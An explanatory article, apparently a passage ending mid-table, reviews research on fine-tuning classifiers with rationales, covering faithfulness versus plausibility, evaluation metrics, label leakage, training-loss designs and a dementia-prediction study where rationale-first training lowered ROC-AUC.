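# Training classifiers on explanations: do rationales improve accuracy or only plausibility?

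## What rationales are and what training on them might improve

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled with the correct category. Some researchers also attach a reason for each label, called a rationale, and train the classifier on both. People once had to write rationales by hand, but language models now write them by the thousand. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe adding rationales as close to a default step in training small models, but they found that adding rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks they tried.

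A rationale is a reason given for a label, either as free text or as marks on the parts of the input that support it. For example, a clip from a camera above a back door might show a bear crossing the lawn at night and sniffing at the door, with the label "abnormal". To explain the label, an annotator might write, "A bear has come right up to the house, where it could hurt a person or a pet." Or the annotator might write nothing, pick out the frames that show the bear (say, frames 5 to 14 of 16) and draw a box around it in each. Some work uses the word more narrowly. Zhu and colleagues reserve it for reasoning in text, while in the earliest work on the subject it meant only highlighted phrases.

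The bear example is invented, but similar data exist. For *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,203 clips from home cameras, mostly by searching public sites such as YouTube. Annotators tagged each clip as normal, abnormal or "vague abnormal", described the events in up to 200 words and justified the tag in up to 100. They tagged 91 clips "vague abnormal" because the clips gave too little context for them to agree.

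Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large general collection of text or images and trains it further on examples of one task. In label-only training, the usual baseline, the model receives a clip x and adjusts its internal weights to raise the probability of the clip's label y. Zhu and colleagues changed only the target, which became the rationale r followed by y, so the model had to learn to produce the sentence about the bear and then the word "abnormal". Other methods put the rationale after the label or train on it in a separate round.

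### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

"Training on rationales helped" can mean that the classifier became more accurate, labeling more new clips correctly. It can also mean that its explanations improved, since a classifier trained this way often outputs an explanation with its label. An explanation can become more plausible or more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. Researchers also gauge plausibility by comparing an explanation with the reasons people gave.

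Suppose that most abnormal clips in the training data were filmed at night, and that the classifier has learned to rely on the grey tint of night vision. It labels the bear clip "abnormal" because of the tint, then outputs the sentence about the bear because its training rationales usually mentioned whatever animal was in view. The label is right and the reason is convincing, but the reason is not why the classifier chose the label. If the bear were removed, leaving an empty grey lawn, the label would still be "abnormal".

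Suppose the same classifier printed "The picture is grey." That would be a true report of a bad shortcut. No homeowner would find it persuasive, but an engineer would learn more from it than from the sentence about the bear, and could respond by collecting uneventful night footage. Accuracy can also improve without any change in the explanations. Training on twice as many labelled clips, for example, might remove the shortcut but leave the printed sentences unchanged.

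Real classifiers pick up such shortcuts. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier system that distinguished documents about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. It relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

Rationales that mark parts of the input can mislead, just as written ones can. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small video models to cite the frames and boxes behind their answers. They then blacked out the cited boxes and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. On CLEVRER, a set of simulated scenes with colliding objects, hiding the cited boxes overturned 9.7% of correct answers, against 4.5% for the control. On the real videos of NExT-QA, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%,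 although the boxes there had passed a check against an object detector. The difference was small partly because the NExT-QA citations covered only two frames, and the model could still see the object in 14 of the 16. Hiding the object in every frame overturned 10.2% of correct answers, against 5.5% for the control.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue from their distinction that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help people use a system without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with these highlights, because the better-looking ones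 accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the program reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies, and assessed for particular models and inputs.

Their warning is quite relevant to training on rationales. They point out that a text generator trained on human explanations is not guaranteed to be faithful. The training rewards sentences that resemble what a person, or another model, wrote about the clip, so plausibility should rise almost regardless of what else happens. The other two outcomes therefore need separate evidence.

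### Measures of classification

Accuracy is the share of clips that receive the right label. It misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 10 out of 100 clips are abnormal. A classifier that labels every clip normal is 90% accurate. A better classifier flags 12 clips, 6 of them correctly. It misses 4 abnormal clips and raises 6 false alarms, so it is also 90% accurate.

F1 tells the two apart. It combines precision, the share of flagged clips that really are abnormal (6 of 12), with recall, the share of abnormal clips that the classifier flags (6 of 10):

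F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55

A classifier that never predicts the target class gets an F1 of 0. Zhao and colleagues saw this with the open model VILA-13b, which called every home-camera clip normal when the prompt gave no guidance. Its accuracy was 46.05%. Because F1 depends on which class counts as the target, researchers often report it for each class or as the plain average over classes (macro-F1). F1 on a single class can be much lower than overall accuracy. *RB-FT* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.00% accuracy for a rationale-trained classifier of hateful videos, but an F1 of only 23.53% on the rare "hateful" class. Label-only training gave less than half that, 11.11%.

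Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a label. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a way to evaluate the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of abnormal clips caught against the share of normal clips wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal clip scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If two abnormal clips score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal clips score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Halving every score doesn't change the area, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

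That last property makes ROC-AUC useless for checking calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For this, researchers use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins by confidence (Zhu and colleagues use ten), compare average confidence with actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

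Here N is the number of predictions and Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m. Suppose a classifier labels 60 clips with 95% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It labels another 40 with 65% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Lower is better, but a classifier with a low ECE can still be poor. Given equal numbers of normal and abnormal clips, a classifier that guesses at random and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE close to zero.

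All four measures assess only the label, not the explanation. A classifier that relies on the grey-tint shortcut could do well on all of them if the test clips came from the same lopsided collection as the training clips.

### From highlighted phrases to generated text

The idea is older than language models of the current kind. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews and a simple classifier that gives each word a weight. One of the researchers went through 1,800 reviews, highlighting the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or to avoid it, on average between eight and nine per review. They then made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be surer of the original than of the copy. For a positive review x, a copy v and the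 weights w, the condition is

w·x − w·v ≥ μ

where μ sets how much surer it should be. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlights on only half of those reviews were enough for 91.7%.

Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators timed, so they could have labelled about twice as many reviews without it. But training on 800 reviews with highlights gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly more than training on 1,600 without them, though the margin is thin for a test set of 200 reviews. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) later reported that highlights produced by a program helped just as much as human ones, which its authors had not expected.

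Camburu and colleagues went beyond highlights and collected written explanations for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "an adult holds a stick" contradicts "the adult walks away empty-handed". Annotators highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote a explanation of why. Training on these explanations alongside the labels barely changed accuracy, which was 83.96%, against 84.01% for labels alone. In another design, one network generated the explanation and a separate network predicted the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to about 82%, but the share of explanations that the researchers graded as correct, in small samples, rose from 35% to 50%, and to 64% with a better text generator.

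Camburu and colleagues took this as grounds for trusting that the model now produced correct labels for the right reasons. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, that conclusion goes too far, because the grading measured plausibility. The two-network design partly supports it, since the network that picks the label receives no input other than the explanation, so the label does depend on it. But why the first network wrote that explanation is no clearer than before.

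A year later, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) used a language model to write the explanations. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, they collected human explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life, fine-tuned the language model to imitate them, and passed its output to a second model that chose the answer. The second model scored 63.8% with no explanations, 65.5% when trained with human explanations, and 72.6% with generated ones. The comparison favors the generated explanations because they were also available at test time, and the human ones were not.

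Larger models then meant that people no longer had to write the rationales. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 20,000 examples per task and kept only those that led to the correct answer. Xu and colleagues had a video model write its own, prompting it as a "Smart Home Security Expert" to describe the subjects, attributes, actions and scene in its training clips. The training set can be small. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter video model on 900 examples, with rationales of a sentence or two.

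### Reasons to expect a gain, and to doubt one

The case for rationales is that they add information to each example. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit. Zaidan and colleagues described learning from labels alone as a credit assignment problem, because many features of an example could explain its label and a model needs a lot of data to learn which ones do. In the bear clip, the candidates include the bear, the darkness, the grey tint, the lawn and the camera angle. A sentence about the bear, or a box around it, rules out most of them. Xu and colleagues argue that when footage is unfamiliar, a model trained on labels alone has to learn what the footage looks like and what the labels mean at the same time, and with few examples it tends to learn superficial correlations. They argue that rationales let the model learn what the footage looks like first.

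There is also some evidence that shortcuts to the correct label do not produce a correct explanation. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on only the second statement of each pair, although the task requires both. It still got 66 of 100 labels right, because certain words tend to go with certain labels. A matching network trained to write explanations from the same input got about 7 in 100 right. This does not show that learning to write explanations improves the labels, and doing so did not improve them when the same researchers trained a network on both.

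The main doubt about rationales is that whoever writes one has usually seen the label already, and may be justifying a known answer rather than working one out. Rajani and colleagues call an explanation produced before the answer "reasoning" and one produced after it "rationalization". Zhao and colleagues mention the case of a dog engaging with a person. If the person lives there, the dog is playing and the scene is normal, but otherwise the dog may be fending off an intruder. The same writer would describe play if told that the clip is normal, and an intruder if told that it is abnormal. Both rationales would read well, but the writer would have guessed the person's identity from the label, so a classifier trained on such text gets no more information than the label already provides.

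Written rationales often reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues could recover the correct label from the explanation alone, without the two statements, 96.83% of the time. When Rajani and colleagues supplied human explanations at test time as well as in training, accuracy rose to 89.8%, which they present only as an upper bound because the writers had seen the answers. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) manually examined 1,221 explanations from a later version of the Rajani collection. About 88% added no background knowledge, and 45% revealed the answer while adding nothing else. For a question about where to find a cheap book, one annotator wrote only "discount shop retail shop".

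This depends partly on how carefully the rationales are written. Sun and colleagues also examined ECQA, a set of more carefully written explanations for the same kind of question, and raters found background knowledge in 86% of a sample. After controlling for leaked answers, the researchers found that including just 5% of the good rationales in training could raise performance by 47.22% on the first collection and 57.14% on ECQA. Rationales from T5, a language model of the time, gave a weaker training signal than the human ones. Today's generators write far better than T5, but one that has seen the label can still justify it after the fact as easily as a person can.

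## How rationales are generated and built into training

Researchers have to choose which model writes the rationales (the teacher) and whether it sees the label. They also have to discard the bad rationales, decide how to arrange each rationale and label for the model being trained (the student), and decide what the student should write after training.

### Choosing and prompting a teacher

A larger teacher tends to write more useful rationales. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared two teachers, PaLM with 540 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, using a T5 student with 220 million. On ANLI, a difficult collection of natural language inference problems, the student reached 43.58% accuracy when trained on labels alone, 48.15% with GPT-NeoX's rationales and 49.58% with PaLM's. On commonsense questions, the choice of teacher changed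 the student's accuracy by only 0.04 points.

A model can also write the explanations it is trained on. *ILLUME* (Brack, Schramowski and colleagues, 2023) used MAGMA, a model that handles images and text. Given a picture, a question and the correct answer, MAGMA wrote up to 25 explanations at different levels of randomness, most of which were unusable. *VCORE* (2025) notes that the reasoning newer models write for their own training also often contains invented or irrelevant words.

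Prompts differ mainly in whether they include the new input's label. Hsieh and colleagues left it out. They wrote about ten examples, each with an input, a rationale and a label, and the teacher produced a rationale and label for every new input. When the teacher's label is wrong, if a human label replaces it and nobody checks the rationale, the student learns from a mismatched pair, such as the label "abnormal" with an argument that a clip is normal. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) notes that a generated rationale is not guaranteed to agree with its label, so researchers have to test for agreement.

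For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had Hunyuan-turbo, a commercial model from Tencent, write 252,507 rationales for 34 Chinese text datasets. Each prompt contained the text, the correct label and a request for the reasoning that leads to it. In trials, annotators scored rationales much higher when the prompt included the label, probably because the model no longer had to solve the task while explaining it. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the rationales wordier and more alike. Wrong labels produced rambling, incoherent rationales, so the researchers cleaned the labels first. Three commercial models voted on each label, and people reviewed the ones that the majority rejected.

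The annotators' scores measure plausibility. One criterion was called "faithfulness", but it meant fidelity to the text and the given label, not to how any model reached its decision.

### Filtering, and what it lets through

In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used hospital discharge notes to predict whether a patient would die within 30 or 90 days. They withheld the label from the teacher, sampled up to five answers per note, and kept the first explanation that followed the required format and ended in the correct label. If all five failed, they dropped the note.

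This removes training examples, including some from the small group of patients who died. But Yoon and colleagues point out that the dropped notes may also be the noisiest. They imagine a patient who leaves hospital in stable condition and dies in a car crash on the way home. Nothing in the note predicts the death, so a teacher that has to keep trying until it explains the death will make up a medical cause. A label-conditioned prompt, which shows the teacher the correct label, encourages the same kind of fabrication on the first try.

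Reaching the right label is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. A teacher that guesses at random between two labels and writes a rationale to match will get the label right at least once in five tries for about 97% of the examples (1 − 0.5⁵). A more competent teacher can still give a false rationale for a correct label. "A dog has escaped from its owner" is false of the bear clip, but it leads to "abnormal" and would pass the filter. Similarly, one explanation generated by Rajani and colleagues reads "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing", which is untrue but points to a sensible answer, "relaxation".

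If the prompt contains the label, checking the final answer is even less informative, because the teacher can just copy the label. Shi, Bian and colleagues still found some rationales that ended in the wrong label, and handled them with rules and manual revision. Brack and colleagues instead compared each candidate with a human explanation and kept those whose wording overlap scored at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes a lot of nonsense, but also good explanations that use different words. For a task without human explanations, they had people mark the candidates that fitted.

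### Label leakage

A rationale leaks the label if a reader could work out the label from it without seeing the input. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing people a rationale and the answer options but not the question. People picked the correct answer for 43% of the rationales in the Rajani collection and for 78% of those in ECQA, the more carefully written set.

An explanation that leaks the answer can still be good for a human reader. For example, one question is about which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee in, and the rationale is that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers. This gives away the answer but also supplies a relevant fact. Leakage becomes a problem when a classifier receives the rationale as input and learns to take the answer from it instead of working it out from the question.

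Removing the label word from a rationale doesn't always stop it from leaking the label. Sun and colleagues noticed that ECQA rationales always explain the correct option first and then reject the others. They trained a T5 model with rationales on 5% of the examples, then supplied rationales at test time. Accuracy was 93.94% with the sentences in their original order and 76.66% with them shuffled. A model trained on shuffled rationales scored about 86% on both versions. A teacher could similarly leak labels for the camera clips, for example by starting every rationale for an abnormal clip with "Unfortunately".

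### Five ways to train on a rationale

In the formulas below, x, y and r are again the input, label and rationale, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rationale's tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The expression p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to the correct label after reading the input. Training lowers −log p, which is 0.69 when the probability is one half, 0.11 when it is 0.9 and zero when it is 1. Label-only training therefore has the loss

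L = −log p(y | x)

**Rationale-first.** The student learns to write the rationale and then the label:

L = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁…rₜ₋₁) − log p(y | x, r)

After training, the student model has to write its whole rationale before it can give a label. The label term in the training loss depends on the teacher's rationale, but in use the student has only its own, so a mistake in it can carry over to the label. For example, if the student writes that the bear is the family's dog, "normal" is the natural label to give next.

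From each of two tasks, Shi, Bian and colleagues took 200 examples that a student model with seven billion parameters got right when it answered directly but wrong when it wrote a rationale first. Most of the errors came from misreading part of the text, not from faulty logic. The rationales covered the whole text, which gave the student more chances to misread something than if it had used only the decisive part.

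A correct rationale doesn't guarantee the right label. In one example from *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly counted two gas planets among the eight in a table, but then concluded that half of the planets are made mainly of gas.

If r leaks the label, p(y | x, r) quickly approaches 1 and the label term falls to almost zero. The student then has to learn to classify almost entirely from the rationale tokens, and in effect it chooses the label while writing the rationale.

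**Label-first.** Swapping the order gives

L = −log p(y | x) − Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, y, r₁…rₜ₋₁)

The student can stop after the label, so classification takes no more compute than with label-only training. A mistake in the rationale that follows can't change the label. Bad training rationales can still do harm, because both loss terms adjust the same weights. If the student writes a rationale, it writes one for the label it has just given, even if that label is wrong. Which order gives better accuracy is unsettled, according to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*.

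**A separate rationale task.** Hsieh and colleagues put a short prefix before each input to tell the student whether to produce the label or the rationale. The loss is

L = L_label + λ L_rationale

where L_label is the label-only loss, L_rationale is the loss for writing r from x alone, and λ sets how much the rationale task counts. In use, the student gets the label prefix and writes only the label. A mistake in a training rationale affects the label only through the shared weights. But since the student produces the two outputs in separate runs, it may call the bear clip "normal" and, when asked for a rationale, describe a dangerous animal.

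With PaLM as the teacher and the small T5 model as the student, Hsieh and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Training | e-SNLI (inference) | ANLI (inference) | Commonsense questions | SVAMP (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 88.38% | 43.58% | 62.19% | 62.63% |
| Rationale-first | 88.88% | 43.50% | 61.37% | 63.00% |
| Separate task | 89.51% | 49.58% | 63.29% | 65.50% |

The rationales were the same in the last two rows, so the difference comes from how the student used them. Apart from ANLI, the gains over label-only training are small, between 1.1 and 2.9 points. But with only 12.5% of the e-SNLI examples, the method beat label-only training on the full set. A larger T5 model, with 770 million parameters, also outperformed PaLM itself on ANLI using 80% of the training data, though PaLM had seen only a few examples in its prompt.

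Yoon and colleagues combined a separate label loss with a rationale-first target. They attached a small classifier to the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before any rationale, and trained it together with the text output:

L = L_gen + L_cls

Here L_gen is the rationale-first loss and L_cls is the loss of the attached classifier. L_gen was kept because, when the classifier was trained alone, the model produced almost nothing but gibberish after 11 passes through the data. In use, the attached classifier gives a probability without any generated text, and the model can write an explanation on request.

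On the 90-day task, the model's ROC-AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.836 for a small conventional network. On the 30-day task, both scored about 0.858. The other baselines were prompted language models. No baseline was the same language model fine-tuned on labels alone, so the scores don't show what the rationales contributed. The predicted probability and the explanation also sometimes disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.61 on both mortality tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. A doctor could therefore see a high probability of death alongside an explanation of why the patient should survive.

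**Two-stage training.** The student first learns to write rationales and then, starting from the resulting weights, learns the labels:

Stage 1: L₁ = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁…rₜ₋₁)

Stage 2: L₂ = −log p(y | x)

Xu and colleagues trained their video classifiers this way. Once trained, the student needs to produce only the label. Errors in the rationales affect the second stage's starting weights, though training on correct labels may undo some of the damage. That training may also weaken the student's ability to write rationales. Yoon and colleagues found that text quality began to decline as soon as they trained on classification alone, so after the second stage the student may no longer write good explanations.

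**Rationale as extra input.** The classifier reads the rationale and doesn't have to write it:

L = −log p(y | x, r)

This is the same as the label term in rationale-first training, except that r comes from outside the classifier and must be supplied for every new input. Hsieh and colleagues rejected this design because it requires running a large language model for as long as the classifier is in use. Any error in the rationale also becomes part of the classifier's input.

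### Rationale as input in CAGE

Rajani and colleagues used this last design in their 2019 system, Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE). GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, writes the explanations, and BERT, a model suited to classification, chooses the answer. BERT scores each answer choice separately, reading it with the question and the generated explanation, and the choice with the highest score becomes the answer.

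Rajani and colleagues tried two ways of generating explanations with GPT. In the first, the prompt contained the question and the answer choices, followed by "commonsense says", and GPT continued from there. This method doesn't require an answer, so GPT can also write an explanation for a new question. In the second, the prompt also contained an answer, followed by "because". During training, this was the correct answer. For a new question, the correct answer isn't known, so the system has to predict one first, and GPT then writes an explanation to justify that prediction.

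An explanation written before the answer can help BERT choose, because GPT may add a fact that BERT has not used. An explanation written afterwards depends on the answer already chosen, so if that answer is wrong, the explanation will probably support it. The two kinds of explanation were often hard to tell apart. For a question about where a hiker puts food, the explanation written before the answer was "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" and the one written after was "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". For the knitting question, the explanation written after the answer only repeated the question. People who saw only the explanation guessed the model's answer 42% of the time for both kinds.

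The first version isn't completely free of hindsight either. GPT wasn't given the answer to the question it was explaining, but it had learned from explanations by people who were given the answer and told to say why it was the most appropriate one.

On the original test, which had three choices per question, the first version scored 64.7%, about 10 points above the best earlier system. The second version beat that system by about 6 points. On a revised test with five choices, BERT did worse with the generated explanations (55.7%) than without them (56.7%). In some of the failures, BERT chose a wrong answer even though the explanation contained the right one. For example, one explanation said that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens, and "dresser drawers" was among the choices.

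Misleading explanations reduced accuracy more. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 explanations to make them misleading, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% of a model without explanations. One rewritten explanation, for a question about what happens when a couple with money problems buys things, was "buying more will alleviate stress".

The best score on the revised test, 58.2%, came from a classifier that received human explanations in training but none at test time. This approach would remove the need for a generator, but Sun and colleagues got the opposite result with T5 on the same dataset. Their model scored 57.00% when it never saw a rationale. When every training example came with a human rationale and the test examples had none, accuracy fell to 48.24%, or to 38.08% with shuffled ECQA rationales. The model had probably come to depend on rationales, which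 were missing at test time. Supplying T5-generated rationales in both training and testing gave only about 44%.

A good rationale can help as an input, though. Sun and colleagues also used QuaRTz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another. Each question comes with a general statement that doesn't give away the answer, for example that a denser substance weighs more than the same volume of a less dense one. Adding the statements in both training and testing raised accuracy from 70.88% to 81.51%. However, people wrote those statements, and a classifier in practical use would need a source for them.

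### How much each token counts

Most fine-tuning software averages the loss over all target tokens. Suppose the rationale for the bear clip has 60 tokens and the label "abnormal" has one. Writing ℓ for the loss on a single token, the total is

L = [ℓ(r₁) + … + ℓ(r₆₀) + ℓ(y)] / 61

The label carries 1/61 of the weight (about 1.6%). Suppose the average loss on a rationale token is 1 and the student is still guessing between two labels, so ℓ(y) is 0.69. Learning to label this clip perfectly would lower the total by 0.69/61, or about 0.011. Cutting the loss on every rationale token by just over 1% would lower it by the same amount. A student could therefore appear to be learning well while improving only its phrasing. The imbalance can be much larger. Perek and colleagues cite a dataset in which the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the answer.

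The obvious remedy is to average the label tokens and the rationale tokens separately and then add the two averages:

L = mean ℓ(label tokens) + mean ℓ(rationale tokens)

In the bear example, this raises the label's share of the weight from 1.6% to 50%. Shi, Bian and colleagues compared both kinds of averaging with labels and rationales as separate tasks. The student models output only the label at test time, and the scores are averages over five tasks.

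| Student size (parameters) | Label-only | All tokens averaged together | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.39 | 70.47 | 77.03 |
| 7 billion | 88.51 | 86.98 | 88.81 |
| 32 billion | 91.38 | 90.99 | 91.78 |

The same rationales lowered the score under one kind of averaging and raised it under the other. Weighting the two averages equally worked better than any of the unequal weightings tested. The gain was substantial for the smallest student model but less than half a point for the two larger ones.

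Perek and colleagues applied separate averages to rationale-first training and changed the weights over time:

L = w_t × L_think + w_a × L_answer

The answer weight w_a stays at 1 while the reasoning weight w_t falls smoothly from 1 to 0.5, so the answer's share of the weight grows from a half to two thirds. In three models tested on questions about images, accuracy rose by between 0.15 and 2.43 points over ordinary averaging. For one model, separate averages with fixed weights added 0.18 points on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. That is about four more correct answers on a test of 2,017 questions, too few to mean much.

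Much of the largest gain, 2.43 points, could come from the model reaching an answer more often rather than reasoning better. Perek and colleagues counted the marker that closes the reasoning as part of the answer, so their loss also gave more weight to learning when to stop. The share of that model's outputs that never reached an answer, which count as wrong, fell from 4.76% to 2.78%.

Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, went further and removed the reasoning from the loss for part of the training. Their first stage trains on the full sequence. In the second, the model still reads the reasoning, but only the answer tokens count toward the loss. This differs from the two-stage training described above because, at inference, the student still has to write its reasoning before the answer.

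Average accuracy for an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 70.69% to 77.91%. Nearly all of the gain came from one of the four test sets, a collection of mathematics problems on which accuracy rose from 51.80% to 81.16%. Accuracy on the other three changed little. The second stage also added training time, which may explain part of the gain. One model trained only on the answers from the start also had good accuracy, but it never produced the required format.

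Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, tried to shift weight towards the specific reasoning, rather than the answer, and away from stock phrases such as "based on the user's request". To find the stock phrases, they paired each input in 1% of the training data with the output of a different example, then fine-tuned a model on the mismatched pairs. Such a model can learn only what doesn't depend on the input. If it predicts a token better than the original model did, the token counts as boilerplate. Training then gives more weight to whichever group of tokens currently has the higher loss, usually the reasoning. On four tests of planning and tool use, the average score of one model rose from 52.5 to 59.3.

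Those were not classification tasks, and the method might work badly on classification. A label such as "abnormal" recurs in thousands of outputs, always in the same position, so a model trained on mismatched pairs could learn to expect it there. The method would then treat the label as boilerplate and could give it less weight. *VCORE* proposes setting weights token by token, on the grounds that many tokens are either too easy or too ambiguous to teach the student much. Anyone using such a scheme to train a classifier needs to check that the label keeps enough weight.

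## Putting the rationale before or after the label

Rationale-first and label-first training use the same text in a different order. When Shi and colleagues compared the two orders, label-first students scored roughly 3 to 7 points higher. Rationale-first training can also do worse than label-only training, as it did in a large experiment with medical records.

### Predicting dementia from health records

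In *Supervised Fine-tuning with Synthetic Rationale Data Hurts Real-World Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict whether a person would develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. They used the records of 42,566 people from UK Biobank, a large British health research database, of whom 8,802 (20.7%) later developed dementia. The rest were controls with a similar mix of sexes and of ages at the end of the record. Each record lists diagnoses, cognitive test results and lifestyle measures, with the person's age at the time. For people who developed dementia, the researchers deleted everything from the last year before the diagnosis. On average, a person's record contains fewer than 18 of the 1,167 possible entries.

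Su and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 each record with its correct label and prompted it to write a rationale for that label using only evidence in the record. They tried a free paragraph of six to eight sentences and a stepwise version that lists the relevant events, weighs them and concludes. In both formats, the student learned to write the rationale and then a 0 or a 1. For label-only training, they left the space for reasoning empty. *ReMedi*, another recent paper on health records, by Cao, Chen and colleagues, also uses known outcomes to generate pairs of rationales and answers.

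The experiment tested every combination of the three formats, three training-set sizes, four learning rates, two base models and seven ways of generating the output, for a total of 504 configurations. It used the same 853 test cases for each configuration.

| Training target | Mean ROC-AUC | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 0.734 | 0.849 |
| Free rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 |
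| Stepwise rationale, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 |

Even the best rationale-first configuration scored below the label-only median of 0.755. Su and colleagues report P-values below 10⁻⁵⁰ for the differences between the means. These overstate the evidence, because the 504 configurations come from only 72 trained models, each run in seven ways, but a gap of 0.13 is large enough to be convincing without them.

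More data widened the gap between label-only and rationale training. As the training set grew from about 1,500 to about 15,300 examples, the label-only mean rose from 0.707 to 0.771, while free rationales gained 0.030 and stepwise rationales gained almost nothing. A more reasoning-oriented base model didn't help rationale training either. Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-7B by 0.030 with label-only training, but lost by 0.033 with free rationales and by 0.020 with stepwise ones. The evidence is limited to one illness in one cohort, and to student models of seven or eight billion parameters.

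### Reading a score off the model

ROC-AUC depends on how finely a model's scores rank people, so a format that produces coarse scores will do badly even if its yes-or-no answers are good. Su and colleagues took the score from the step at which the student writes its label:

score = σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the raw values the model assigns to "1" and "0" at that step, and σ converts their difference to a number between 0 and 1. In principle this gives a finely graded score for every format.

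How much does the grading matter? When two people tie, ROC-AUC counts the pair as half right. If a classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, the area therefore reduces to a simple average:

ROC-AUC = (share of cases flagged + share of controls cleared) / 2

The best label-only model flagged about 48% of the people who developed dementia and cleared 96% of the controls. Its yes-or-no answers alone would give (0.48 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.72, well below the 0.849 it reached with graded scores. The best free-rationale model flagged 41% and cleared 87%, which gives 0.64, compared with 0.698 with graded scores.

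The label-only model's yes-or-no answers outperform the rationale-first model's graded scores, so coarse scoring can't explain the whole gap between the two models. It could explain some of it, because the gap is 0.15 with graded scores and only about 0.08 with yes-or-no answers.

The likely reason is that a rationale-first student gives its score after writing its rationale. Suppose the records justify a 30% risk for one person and a 5% risk for another. If the student always writes the likeliest next word, both people will probably get a reassuring rationale, and a low score after it. Most of the difference between them is gone. To recover it, one would have to sample many rationales for each person and average the scores:

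p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Su and colleagues' results also appear to contain a scoring error. Label-only training has no rationale to vary, so the generation settings should barely affect the score. But the mean score was about 0.768 under most settings and 0.615 under one. That setting combined top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, with a low temperature, which makes the most likely token even more probable. The software probably discarded the less likely label before the score was read, leaving values of almost exactly 0 or 1. This lowered the label-only average, so it doesn't explain why label-only training scored higher.

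### The same text after the label

Su and colleagues always put the rationale before the label, so their experiment can't show whether the order matters. They offer two explanations for the damage. One is that a plausible medical story emphasises facts other than those that separate cases from controls, so a student model trained to generate the story learns the wrong facts. The other is that the label makes up less than 2% of the tokens in the target, so it contributes little to the training loss. Neither explanation depends on the order, because label-first training would use the same stories at the same length.

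Shi and colleagues did compare the two orders, on Chinese text tasks and with label-conditioned rationales. The scores are averages over five tasks:

| Student size (parameters) | Label-only | Rationale-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.39 | 61.25 | 68.09 |
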